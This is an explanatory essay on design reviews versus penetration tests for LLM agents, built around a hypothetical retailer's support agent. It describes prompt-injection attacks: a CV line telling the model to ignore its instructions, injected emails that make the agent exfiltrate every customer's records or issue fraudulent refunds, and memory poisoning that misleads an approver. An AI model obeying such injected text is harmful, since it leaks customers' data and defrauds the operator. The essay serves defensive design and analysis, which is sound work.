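# Design-Time Security Reviews and Penetration Tests of AI Systems: What Each Can Establish About Deployment Risk

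## The two activities and the example system

An organisation that builds software around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, has to decide whether to release that software to real users. This is the go-live decision, in which a named person or body agrees that the system may enter production with whatever risk remains. Deployment risk is how likely attacks are to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, given how people will use the system and for how long. Controls reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it, and someone has to accept or refuse what is left, which is called residual risk.

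Two established activities supply evidence for that decision. A design-time security review examines a system's planned or actual architecture (its components, data flows, permissions and controls) to find what could go wrong, without attacking the running system. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a running system, carried out under agreed rules to show which weaknesses an attacker can exploit and with what effect. Both come from ordinary software security. AI red teaming is a newer term for adversarial probing of an AI model or system for harmful or unintended behaviour. It overlaps with penetration testing but often covers only the model. An organisation can combine its evidence into one argument by writing an assurance case, which links a claim about the system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions the link depends on.

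### Reviewing a design

A review relies mostly on documents and discussion. McGraw (2006) describes the usual process in *Architectural Risk Analysis*, a chapter of his textbook on software security. The analysts read the specifications and architecture documents, argue about how the product works, decide where the system's boundary lies and how sensitive its data are, and agree on which attackers to consider (whether to include insiders, for instance). They also study the code or a working version if either exists, but neither is required. They then sketch attacks, weigh the planned controls against the attackers' capabilities, estimate how probable each attack is and how much it would harm the organisation, and rank the results. McGraw recommends drawing a one-page box-and-arrow diagram first, because on many projects hardly anyone can say what the software does.

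The review produces a ranked list of risks, with recommended countermeasures and advice on where to spend a limited budget. Risk here means probability times impact, and McGraw admits that the probability estimates are extremely rough. He prefers high, medium and low to figures like 68.5%, which he considers falsely precise. *Risk Analysis in Software Design* (Verdon and McGraw, 2004) had already called risk analysis a "business-level decision-support tool", which seems about right. It gives decision-makers reasoned judgements, whose quality depends on the people who make them.

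Outside reviewers are preferred because designers carry assumptions about their own system and its risks. McGraw thinks specialists from elsewhere are better placed to "assume nothing". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends to software producers the practice *Review the Software Design to Verify Compliance with Security Requirements*, which calls for a review by a qualified person who took no part in the design, by automated tools, or by both. A review costs least before anyone writes code, but a running system also has an architecture to review. McGraw considers a single review inadequate at any stage because the risks change as the requirements and design do.

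Every review needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access and resources, and to what end. The analysts also mark trust boundaries on their picture, the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. One example is the point where a form filled in by a stranger reaches a company's database. McGraw complained in 2006 that Microsoft was using "threat modeling" to mean the entire review, when it should mean only the description of the attackers. Microsoft's usage seems to have spread. NIST (2021), for example, recommends threat modeling as a way to find security problems in a design. A document titled "threat model" may therefore describe attackers or analyse an architecture, so it helps to check which it does.

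A review looks mainly for design flaws, which are weaknesses in the architecture that remain even if programmers build every component exactly as specified. An implementation bug is a mistake in coding or configuring a sound design. Cigital (2012), the software-security firm where McGraw then worked, put an example of each on a slide. The bug was gets(), a C function that copies input into memory without checking its length, so an overlong line overwrites adjacent memory. The flaw was a design that never makes two parties prove who they are, which lets an attacker in the middle read or alter their messages. A programmer can fix the bug by replacing one line, but careful coding can't fix the flaw because the code already does what the design specifies.

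McGraw attributes 50% of security problems to design flaws. The figure is twenty years old and concerns conventional software, so it is a reason to review designs but not a reliable estimate for AI systems.

### Attacking a running system

*CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes penetration testing as a way to gain confidence in a system's security by trying to break through part or all of it with the methods a real attacker might choose. The tester needs a running system, permission to attack it and an agreed scope, so testing tends to happen late, when the system is mostly built. Testers often come from outside the organisation. Under the CHECK scheme, for example, NCSC-assured companies test the networks of public bodies and critical national infrastructure. The UK government's skill definition, *Penetration testing*, says that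 testers help set the scope, map the environment, look for publicly known vulnerabilities, exploit them where appropriate, and report the problems and ways to mitigate them.

Each successful attack in the report is a finding about exploitability, meaning whether a given attacker can turn a given weakness into a security failure under stated conditions. When the target is a language model, the word "penetration" itself needs redefining. The stated conditions include what the testers knew. In a black-box test, they get the running system and no inside information. McGraw (2005), in *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?*, considered this far inferior to a test in which the testers know something about the architecture and, ideally, have a complete risk analysis, so that they can target the most risk-prone parts. He noted that real attackers also choose their targets. On that view, the ranked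 list from the design review informs the go-live decision, and penetration testers can also use it to decide where to start.

Sources differ somewhat on how much an organisation should rely on such tests. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a glossary entry for software testers, likens the test to a financial audit, in which the finance team tracks the money day to day and the auditor checks that its processes work but does not do the bookkeeping. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, gives testing a larger role. It would put active adversarial testing at the core of security audits, partly because testers can find critical vulnerabilities that highly qualified in-house teams have missed. Like the glossary entry, though, it recommends that such testing complement in-house security work and never replace it.

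### Red teaming and how far the term stretches

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to the red pieces that stood for the enemy in Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. American simulations in the Cold War also used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams on classified computer systems.

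The practice is new in AI. Participants, who may be the developer's own employees, outside specialists or conference-goers, interact with a model and try to draw incorrect or harmful output from it. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest such exercise up to then. Testers can report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated procedure and definition of success. The usefulness of this rate depends partly on whether the testers acted as an adaptive attacker would, studying the defence and changing the attack until it worked.

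Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone committed to it, and that AI companies have narrowed it to finding misbehaviour in existing models. They would extend it over seven stages, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At the design stage, it asks how components might interact unexpectedly, how someone could corrupt or intercept the data flows, and whether the planned oversight would work. Much of this amounts to a design-time security review, although the proposal also covers matters that a security reviewer would not normally consider, such as whether the product might fail commercially.

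Their complaint about narrowness is convincing, because a model is only one part of a deployed system and much can go wrong in the other parts. But if "red teaming" is widened to cover both an afternoon of hostile prompts and a critique of the architecture, a buyer learns very little from a supplier's statement that it has red-teamed a product, and has to ask what the team did. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer cleanly to probabilistic systems.

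### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent is an AI system whose model chooses and calls tools that do things such as send email or query a database. Its designers worry most about prompt injection, an attack in which text from an untrusted source acts as an instruction to a language model. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the model processes, such as an email.

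In December 2025, the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model follows this line as an instruction, even though it received the line as data.

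To web developers, this tends to look like SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a careless program builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then read or change the entire database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

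A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted content as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can screen the content for attacks, mark it as data, or train the model to prioritize the real instructions. David C argues that all these measures try to impose a distinction that the technology itself does not make. They make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. In most of the post, David C claims only that a complete fix may never come, but in one place claims that the risk cannot be mitigated. The argument supports only the weaker claim, because it is based on how current models work and does not prove anything about every future model, though the difference hardly matters to someone deciding about a system now.

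David C suggests a different comparison, with an older problem called the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also maintained a billing file, so it had permission to write to that file, which ordinary users lacked. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe an attack in which the user names the billing file as the debugging file. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there, and the debugging output overwrites the billing data. The user doesn't have to bypass a permission check, because the compiler uses its own authority to write to the file on the user's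 behalf.

A designer can repair a deputy of that kind, for instance by making the compiler open the user's file with the user's permissions. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody knows how to make the equivalent repair inside the model. Designers should therefore assume that an injection lets an attacker do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. Protection then has to come mainly from deterministic controls, such as permission checks, which ordinary code enforces outside the model and whose outcome does not depend on the text that reaches the model. Researchers have published several architectures based on this principle. According to a rule that David C takes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model that processes information from a party should have no more privileges than that party. If an organisation cannot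 tolerate the remaining risk, the job may be a poor use for an LLM.

### How software security got from one activity to the other

In the 1990s, people mainly used penetration testing on networks, and not always with their employer's approval. In *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, McGraw writes that Silicon Graphics fired Dan Farmer in 1996 over SATAN, a scanner he had written with Wietse Venema to help administrators improve a site's security by breaking into it. Ten years later, according to McGraw, an administrator who did *not* regularly run such a tool was a candidate for dismissal. The method suited networks because everyone knew roughly how a correct one should be set up. Firewalls should block certain ports, and operating systems should be up to date. There is no such standard list for a custom-built application. McGraw called canned tests of these applications "badness-ometers", with a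 scale from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows", because failing one shows that the application is in very bad shape but passing doesn't show that it is secure.

The developers who might have fixed the designs worked apart from security staff. Van Wyk and McGraw (2005), in *Bridging the Gap between Software Development and Information Security*, observed that in large corporations software development had traditionally been about as remote from information security as from human resources. Firms shipped products, waited for someone to find the holes, and patched them. CERIAS (2026), the security research centre at Purdue University, blames this "penetrate-and-patch" culture for an enormous backlog of badly made code, which AI tools are now finding. Firms began to analyse source code alongside the test attacks, and then added architectural risk analysis. In 2008 McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess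 created the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) explains that BSIMM records which security activities an organisation has adopted from a list that now contains 128.

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) places AI at an early stage of this development. The institute (BIML), which McGraw co-founded, compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing and buffer overflows such as those caused by gets(). Most security people now talk about prompt injection and AI red teaming. BIML does not think benchmarks solve the problem, because a model that performs well on security tasks is not necessarily secure. It also cites UC Berkeley research in which systems got near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent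 benchmarks without completing a single task.

McGraw has an interest in this comparison, since he has argued for design analysis for more than twenty years and Cigital had its own commercial process for it. The comparison also understates a little the guidance available now. McGraw told Rik Farrow, in an interview for the computing association USENIX, that before he co-wrote a book on the subject in 2001 there was nowhere to learn how to build secure software. The designer of an LLM system can at least read the NCSC's advice and the European standard it follows, although Fortune (2026) found the guidance as a whole fragmented, with little agreement on where to start. The position in 1998 was easier in one respect, because buffer overflows turned out to have remedies that fix the underlying cause. Prompt injection may have none, which leaves more of the work to the design.

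Penetration testing is still worth doing. McGraw told Farrow that "You cannot pen test your way to security", but his considered view is milder. In *ddj*, a post to a mailing list on secure coding, McGraw (2006) called penetration testing a bad way to start but an ideal way to catch poor decisions about software in the field, which can undo any amount of code review and risk analysis.

### The support agent

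A hypothetical online retailer with 200,000 customers wants an agent to handle its support mail. Customers write about problems such as a late parcel or a cracked kettle. The agent's model receives each email together with the retailer's instructions and chooses which tools to call.

One tool searches the customer records through a shared service account, a login that belongs to software rather than to a person. The agent uses this account for every search, whichever customer has written in, and the account gives access to the records of all 200,000 customers. Another tool issues refunds of up to $200. A third can send email to any address.

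The retailer has not yet put the agent into production. In normal use, a customer with a cracked kettle would send a message, and the agent would find the order in the records, refund $35 and write back to confirm the refund.

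## What the decision to go live has to settle

The support agent shows that it can do its job when it refunds a customer for a cracked kettle. Whoever approves its launch must also consider people who write in to misuse it. This raises six questions, and a design-time review and a penetration test help answer some of them far more than others.

| Question | Design-time review | Penetration test | What else the decision needs |
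|---|---|---|---|
| Which losses are unacceptable? | Lists the losses that the design makes possible | No evidence | A judgement by the business |
| Who could cause them, and how? | Main source of evidence | Confirms that particular routes work | Reports of attacks on similar systems |
| How likely is that over the system's life? | Rough estimates | A success rate for these testers on this version | Some idea of how many people will try |
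| How bad is the worst case? | Main source of evidence | A minimum: the harm that the testers demonstrated | Estimates of legal and business costs |
| Would anyone notice an attack and stop it? | Shows which logs, alerts and shut-offs exist | Shows how staff react, if they get no warning | Monitoring after launch |
| Who accepts the residual risk? | No evidence | No evidence | A named person with the authority to refuse |

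### Answering them for the support agent

The retailer has to decide which losses are unacceptable, because reviewers and testers cannot decide that for it. It may tolerate a few undeserved refunds, since it already expects to lose some money to false claims about broken goods, but probably not a leak of its customer records. It helps to write these limits down before testing starts, because otherwise the launch date is likely to influence how serious a finding looks.

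Anyone who can send an email could attack this agent. The attacker needs no password or inside help, because the agent is meant to read strangers' emails. A reviewer can see this by tracing an email across the trust boundary to the model and then to the tools. A tester can then show that an attack using a particular email succeeds.

Likelihood is the hardest of the six. It depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and how often the retailer changes the system, and a two-week test reveals almost nothing about any of these. Reviewers can offer little more than the ratings of high, medium or low that McGraw recommends. Records of past attacks help, but they can mislead while a technology is still spreading. David C notes that SQL injection dates from the 1990s but did not peak until around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites, and warns that prompt injection could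 follow the same course. One precedent is a weak basis for a forecast, but a retailer that judges the threat by this year's incidents could be badly wrong by the agent's third year.

The worst case is easier to establish. If an injection lets an attacker use the agent's tools, the attacker can search the records of all 200,000 customers, email them to any address and issue refunds. The $200 limit applies to each refund, so unless something also limits the total, 500 fraudulent refunds would cost $100,000. A reviewer can work this out from a list of tools and permissions. A test shows only the minimum an attacker could do. For example, if the agreed rules tell the testers to stop after extracting three customers' records, their report will document a leak of only three.

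Whether anyone would notice an attack depends on the design and on the staff. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which might mean the model's full input and output as well as every tool call. Attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal them early if someone is watching the logs. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires operators to log what the system and its users do but only recommends that they analyse the logs. Unread logs help investigators afterwards but do not stop an attack. Early detection also matters more for some losses than for others. The retailer might reverse a fraudulent refund the next morning, but it cannot recall an email full of customer data.

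### Why a test result does not settle the decision

Suppose the retailer commissions a two-week penetration test, and the testers fail to extract anyone else's data. It would be natural to treat this as permission to launch. The argument against doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A penetration test shows what these testers could do to this version of the system in the time they had.
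2. The go-live decision concerns what any likely attacker could do to this version or a later one, for as long as the system is in use, and how large the loss would be.
3. Other attackers may succeed where the testers failed, later versions may have weaknesses that this one lacks, and the number of successful attacks does not determine the size of the loss.
4. The test result therefore does not settle the decision.

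The first two premises follow more or less from the definitions of a penetration test and a go-live decision. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the third premise, which contains separate claims about attackers, versions and losses.

The retailer can narrow the gap between testers and attackers by hiring better testers, giving them the architecture documents and allowing them more time. But the testers will still have a deadline, unlike attackers. Some weaknesses also appear only rarely. In *AI Red Teaming*, an article for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Spring and Bawa cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs when operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are often hard to reproduce, so a tester could run the program many times without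 seeing one.

Spring and Bawa use the case to argue that AI evaluation belongs within ordinary software testing, where red teaming is one method among several. They also conclude from Rice's theorem that nobody can, in general, prove a non-trivial property of a program ahead of time. The theorem rules out a single method that would work for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, and a short permission check may be simple enough for one. However, nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never obey a malicious email.

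The claim about versions is hard to dispute. The retailer will edit the agent's instructions, add tools and at some point replace the model, and testers who finished in March did not test the model it installs in June. ETSI (2026) made a similar point when it announced a method for continuous, automated assessment, saying that a one-time audit is no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. ETSI was promoting its own specification, but the reasoning seems sound. Retesting after each important change would meet this part of the objection, but it would add to the cost.

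A test result can be seriously misleading about the size of the loss. Suppose one version of the support agent uses the shared service account, while in another, ordinary code restricts each search to the records of the verified customer who wrote in. Testers send the same hundred malicious emails to both, and the model obeys four in each case, so both have an attack success rate of 4%. A successful attacker may get the records of 200,000 people from the first version, but only their own order history from the second.

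A good tester would notice and report the difference, but would find it by checking what the account has permission to read, which is design review work. Defending the test this way therefore means adding some design analysis to it. That is a sensible way to test, and it supports the argument.

When capable testers fail to break a system, their failure is some evidence about how likely other attacks are to succeed. The strength of that evidence depends on how many attacks they tried and how varied those attacks were.

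### When a finding does settle it

A test does sometimes settle the decision, however. If a tester sends one email from an outside account and receives another customer's address, the retailer needs no further study to know that the agent isn't ready.

The reply is correct, but it supports only a decision to stop the launch. The retailer can justify stopping with one realistic attack that causes a loss it has already decided not to accept. Going ahead requires good reason to think that no likely attack will cause such a loss, now or after the next change. A test can prove that such an attack exists by finding one, but it can't prove that none exists, however many attempts fail.

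A successful attack can stop a launch only if the tester had no more access than a real attacker could get and the attack causes a loss the retailer will not accept. A tester who borrows an employee's login and obtains an undeserved $35 refund has found something to fix, but probably not a reason to cancel the launch.

The weakness must also still be there on the day of the decision, and a project team with a launch date will try to fix it first. The team could add a filter that blocks the tester's wording, or restrict the account so that the agent can't read other customers' records. Either repair will stop the attack if the tester sends the same email again, so someone has to look at the design to tell the two repairs apart. David C advises being wary of filters that block particular wording, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. With the restricted account, a rephrased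 email might still fool the model, but the agent couldn't read other customers' records.

A design review can also stop a launch, even without a working attack. If an injected email could expose every customer and nothing outside the model prevents it, the retailer already has a reason not to launch. A review can also support a launch in a way that a test can't, by showing that the design limits even a completely manipulated agent to tolerable harm. The decision then depends little on how easy the agent is to manipulate and mostly on whether the programmers built those limits correctly, which testers are well placed to check.

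### Accepting or refusing what remains

Someone has to formally accept the residual risk. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out a formal procedure for this in US federal agencies. By granting an authorisation to operate, a senior official permits the system to run and explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals and others. The official works from a package that includes the security plan, the assessors' reports and a plan for dealing with known weaknesses. Staff can prepare the package, but the official cannot delegate the decision. The official may also attach conditions to the authorisation or refuse it.

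The retailer has no duty to copy this procedure, but it would be wise to adopt the idea of one named person who can block deployment. That person should be accountable for the losses as well as the benefits. A project manager with a launch date to meet is a poor choice, and so is the tester, who knows how an attack works but not what losses the business can bear.

The signatory also has to understand the risk they are accepting. David C advises buyers to distrust any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer one that can explain how its product reduces the risk. If the paperwork lists prompt injection as solved because the retailer has bought a filter, the signatory has accepted a risk without knowing it.

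The retailer would pay for bad refunds itself, but much of the harm from a leak would fall on its customers, who have no part in the decision. A signature does not resolve this problem, but ETSI offers a partial remedy. Developers who cannot resolve a threat must inform the organisation that operates the system, which must in turn inform end-users, including consumers. Customers would then be warned, but they may have little choice except to shop elsewhere.

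The procedure is only a formality unless refusal is a real possibility. David C leaves open the option of deciding against an LLM because the remaining risk is too high. That decision would not force the retailer to abandon the project. The retailer could, for example, let the model draft replies and have employees search records, handle refunds and send email.

Human approval can also fail, since an employee who approves hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them. If an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires it to build and verify technical measures that make the oversight effective. ETSI also requires organisations to assess the security risks while they are still deciding whether to create the system. Rejecting the system is easiest then, before anyone has built anything or promised a date.

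### What standards and law ask for

ETSI's baseline is the most specific of the current texts. It was first published in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. A full European standard, EN 304 223, replaced it in December 2025, so a contract that still cites the TS number refers to the older version. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the new standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

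In the ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The standard requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the resulting risks. It also requires threat modelling to address any security risk that a new or changed setting creates. It only recommends reviewing the threat model regularly and covering attacks specific to AI. Its examples of such attacks are data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious training data, and model inversion and membership inference, which are techniques for learning about the data behind a model. The standard's introduction lists prompt injection as a risk, but these examples omit it, so a retailer that worked only from them could miss its main problem.

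ETSI's standard also requires developers to have tested whatever they release, as part of a security assessment, and operators to test before deployment. It only recommends independent testers and a new round of security testing after a major update. The provisions do not call for a penetration test by name, and they set no required number of days or attempts and no acceptable success rate. An afternoon of testing by the project team could therefore arguably satisfy them as written. Operators choose their controls based on considerations that include cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance".

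For the support agent, a provision on permissions may matter more than the provisions on testing. ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and that someone assess the risk of those permissions. The agent answers one customer at a time, so it is hard to justify giving it an account that can open all 200,000 records.

TS 104 216, a companion specification on how to assess conformance with the standard, may provide more detail. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK.

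ETSI based its work on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and the two use almost the same words in their provisions on threat analysis and testing. The code is voluntary, so its "shall" provisions are requirements only for organisations that choose to follow it. The government promised to update the code to mirror ETSI's standard, and techUK expected the update soon after January 2026, but the published text still has its original date of 31 January 2025.

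In the United States, NIST's general guide to security testing is Special Publication 800-115, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). It explains how to plan and carry out technical tests, including penetration tests, but sets no general threshold for a sufficient test. It was also written long before LLM agents existed. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes penetration testing but leaves each organisation to decide which systems to test and how often.

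NIST is adapting that catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls fitted to a particular kind of system. In October 2026 it renamed the project, known as COSAiS, to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The plan covers five use cases, including single agents and groups of agents. So far the project page has a concept paper from August 2025 and a discussion draft of an annotated outline (NIST, 2026). The outline covers predictive AI, so the retailer can't yet use an overlay for its agent.

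The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that is a law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. *AI contracts*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the technical solutions must fit the risks and circumstances. Article 15 does not prescribe threat modelling or penetration testing, but Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to analyse foreseeable risks and test high-risk systems against metrics set in advance, before the systems reach the market.

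How much security counts as "appropriate" remains open. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it requires no comparable figure for security. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, since a system that controls a power grid needs far more testing than one that recommends household products. An organisation can therefore comply with every text described here and still have to decide for itself when it has enough evidence.

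These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. An agent that answers emails about parcels and kettles probably isn't high-risk. The retailer may still have duties under data protection law, because the agent handles its customers' personal data.

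## How to carry out a design-time review

The retailer can review its support agent before anyone has finished building it. The procedure has seven steps, and none of them needs a running system:

1. List what is worth protecting and which losses the business will not accept.
2. Draw the components and the data that pass between them.
3. Mark the trust boundaries and every place where untrusted text can enter.
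4. List each tool, the identity it runs under and what that identity may do.
5. Assume that the model obeys the attacker, and write down the worst outcome for each tool and each combination of tools.
6. Choose controls that limit those outcomes.
7. Record every assumption behind the controls, in words that a test could refute.

Most of this is ordinary architectural analysis. Step 5 is the main change for AI systems. When reviewing conventional software, a reviewer spends much of the time asking whether an attacker could take over a component. In step 5, the reviewer follows David C's advice, assumes an injection has succeeded, and works out what damage it could do.

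### Losses, components and boundaries

The retailer wants to protect its customer records, its money and its email address, which customers trust. It might list three unacceptable losses: one customer's data reaches someone else, fraudulent refunds exceed what it already loses to false claims about broken goods, or a criminal uses the retailer's email address to defraud customers. The last is easy to overlook because the agent is supposed to send email.

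Attackers may not rank these losses as the retailer does. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame about a swarm of surveillance drones in which the defending and attacking teams ranked the same four losses differently. The defenders put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. A review that covers only the loss the retailer fears most could therefore miss the one an attacker is trying to cause.

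To draw the diagram, it helps to follow one email through the system. The message about the cracked kettle arrives at the mail server. A program called a harness combines it with the retailer's instructions and passes both to the model. The model outputs a call to the search tool, and the harness runs the search and adds the customer's record to the text. The model then outputs a call to issue a refund and finally one to send a reply. The diagram needs a box for the mail server, the harness, the model, each tool, the customer database, the payment system and the logs, and an arrow for every transfer between them.

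People tend to leave out the harness because it seems to only connect the other parts. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* claims that most real-world failures originate in this "glue code" rather than in the model. The paper offers no figures, but the claim fits this example, where the harness determines which account each tool uses.

The email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the harness, along with its subject line, attachments and sender's name. The database is a less obvious source of untrusted text. If customers can type delivery instructions into their accounts, someone can store an injection there, and the model may read it months later when the agent opens the record. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that retrieved documents and tool responses can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions. The arrow from the database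 to the model therefore crosses a trust boundary too, even though the retailer owns the database.

Another boundary lies between the model and the tools. In Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk*, James Wickett, who runs DryRun Security, says the hardest part is unlearning the idea that the model is the brain and treating it instead as "untrusted compute". For the support agent, this means treating every tool call as if the sender of the latest email had made it.

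### The worst that the tools could do

| Tool | Identity and permissions | Worst outcome if an attacker chooses the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Search records | Shared service account; can read all 200,000 records | The model receives any customer's record, but the search does not send it anywhere |
| Issue refund | Retailer's payment account; up to $200 each time, with no limit on the total | $100,000 lost for every 500 refunds |
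| Send email | Retailer's support address; any text to any recipient | Fraudulent messages that really do come from the retailer |

The reviewer should ask each account's administrator what permissions the account has, rather than infer them from the tool's name or description. A tool called "search" may run under an account that can also edit or delete. OpenAI similarly warns that a company that lets an agent connect to a well-known service has not thereby agreed to everything the agent could do there.

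The search tool and the email tool are much more dangerous together than apart, because an injection can make the agent look up other customers and send the results to an outside address. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so one email might not extract every record, but the attacker can send another. This design flaw therefore puts all 200,000 records at risk.

The same two tools would also help a fraudster write more convincing messages to customers, because the messages could mention the right kettle and order number.

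Three tools make only four combinations of two or more, so the reviewer can consider each combination. In general, n tools make 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations, which is 1,013 for ten tools. The reviewer of a larger agent therefore has to group the tools by whether they read private data, bring in untrusted text, change something or send something out.

OpenAI suggests three terms for recording the result. The *reachable surface* is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible with the controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. In the retailer's first design, a malicious email can lead to a mass leak without any such decision, so the leak is the maximum completed effect.

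### A quick screen for dangerous combinations

A reviewer who has sorted the tools into groups can screen an agent in a few minutes. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The support agent has all three. Removing any one of them prevents the attack, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to get the data out.

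Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this into a rule for designers. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only if a person approves its actions or the designers find another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's criterion of outward communication because it also includes changes such as issuing a refund, which costs money even if no data leaves.

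Meta's example is an assistant that manages a person's inbox. Its designers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or restrict whom it writes to and have the user check its drafts. Only restrictions on what the agent sends would suit the retailer, because a support agent that ignored mail from strangers would miss many customers, and one without order records couldn't confirm a purchase.

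However, the screen gives the same result for an agent that can open one private record as for one that can open 200,000, so it does not replace the worst-case table. Meta also concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Redesigning the support agent

The retailer keeps the agent's job and changes the authority behind each tool.

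**Searches cover only the verified sender's own record.** Before the model receives an email, ordinary code verifies the sender and finds the matching customer number. The search tool no longer accepts a name or number from the model. It uses the number from the code and returns only that customer's record. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports similar advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. An agent should not be able to open a record that the person it acts for cannot open through the normal application.

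Ideally, the database would enforce this restriction itself. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and replacing shared credentials with short-lived ones valid for a single task. A mistake in the search tool would then be less likely to expose everyone's data again.

**Replies go only to the registered address.** The email tool no longer has a recipient field, so the model writes the text and the code sends it to the address in the customer's account.

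**An employee approves every refund above $50.** The code has to add up the refunds on each order, because otherwise an attacker could turn one refund of $200 into four of $50. The employee should see the customer's original email, the order, the amount and the recipient, and not just the model's summary, which can mislead them. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), an attacker plants false information in an assistant's memory. The assistant then calls a fraudulent supplier payment safe because "policy requirements were verified", and a finance employee approves it.

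The retailer then repeats step 5 on the new design. If the model does everything a malicious customer asks, that customer receives their own order history at their own address, and undeserved refunds of up to $50 per order. The retailer can compare this outcome with the losses it listed at the start. The customer with the cracked kettle still gets $35 back without waiting for anyone.

The redesigned agent is no longer dangerous in the same way under Willison's test, because an attacker can extract only their own data. It does not quite satisfy a strict reading of Meta's rule, because it still reads strangers' mail, opens private records and issues small refunds unsupervised. This exception seems reasonable given the small possible loss, but it still belongs in the record of residual risk. The retailer could remove it by sending every refund to an employee.

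A filter that looks for injections may be worth adding, but the worst-case estimate should assume it stops nothing. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker who can retry freely only has to find one of the remaining 5%.

### Writing down the assumptions

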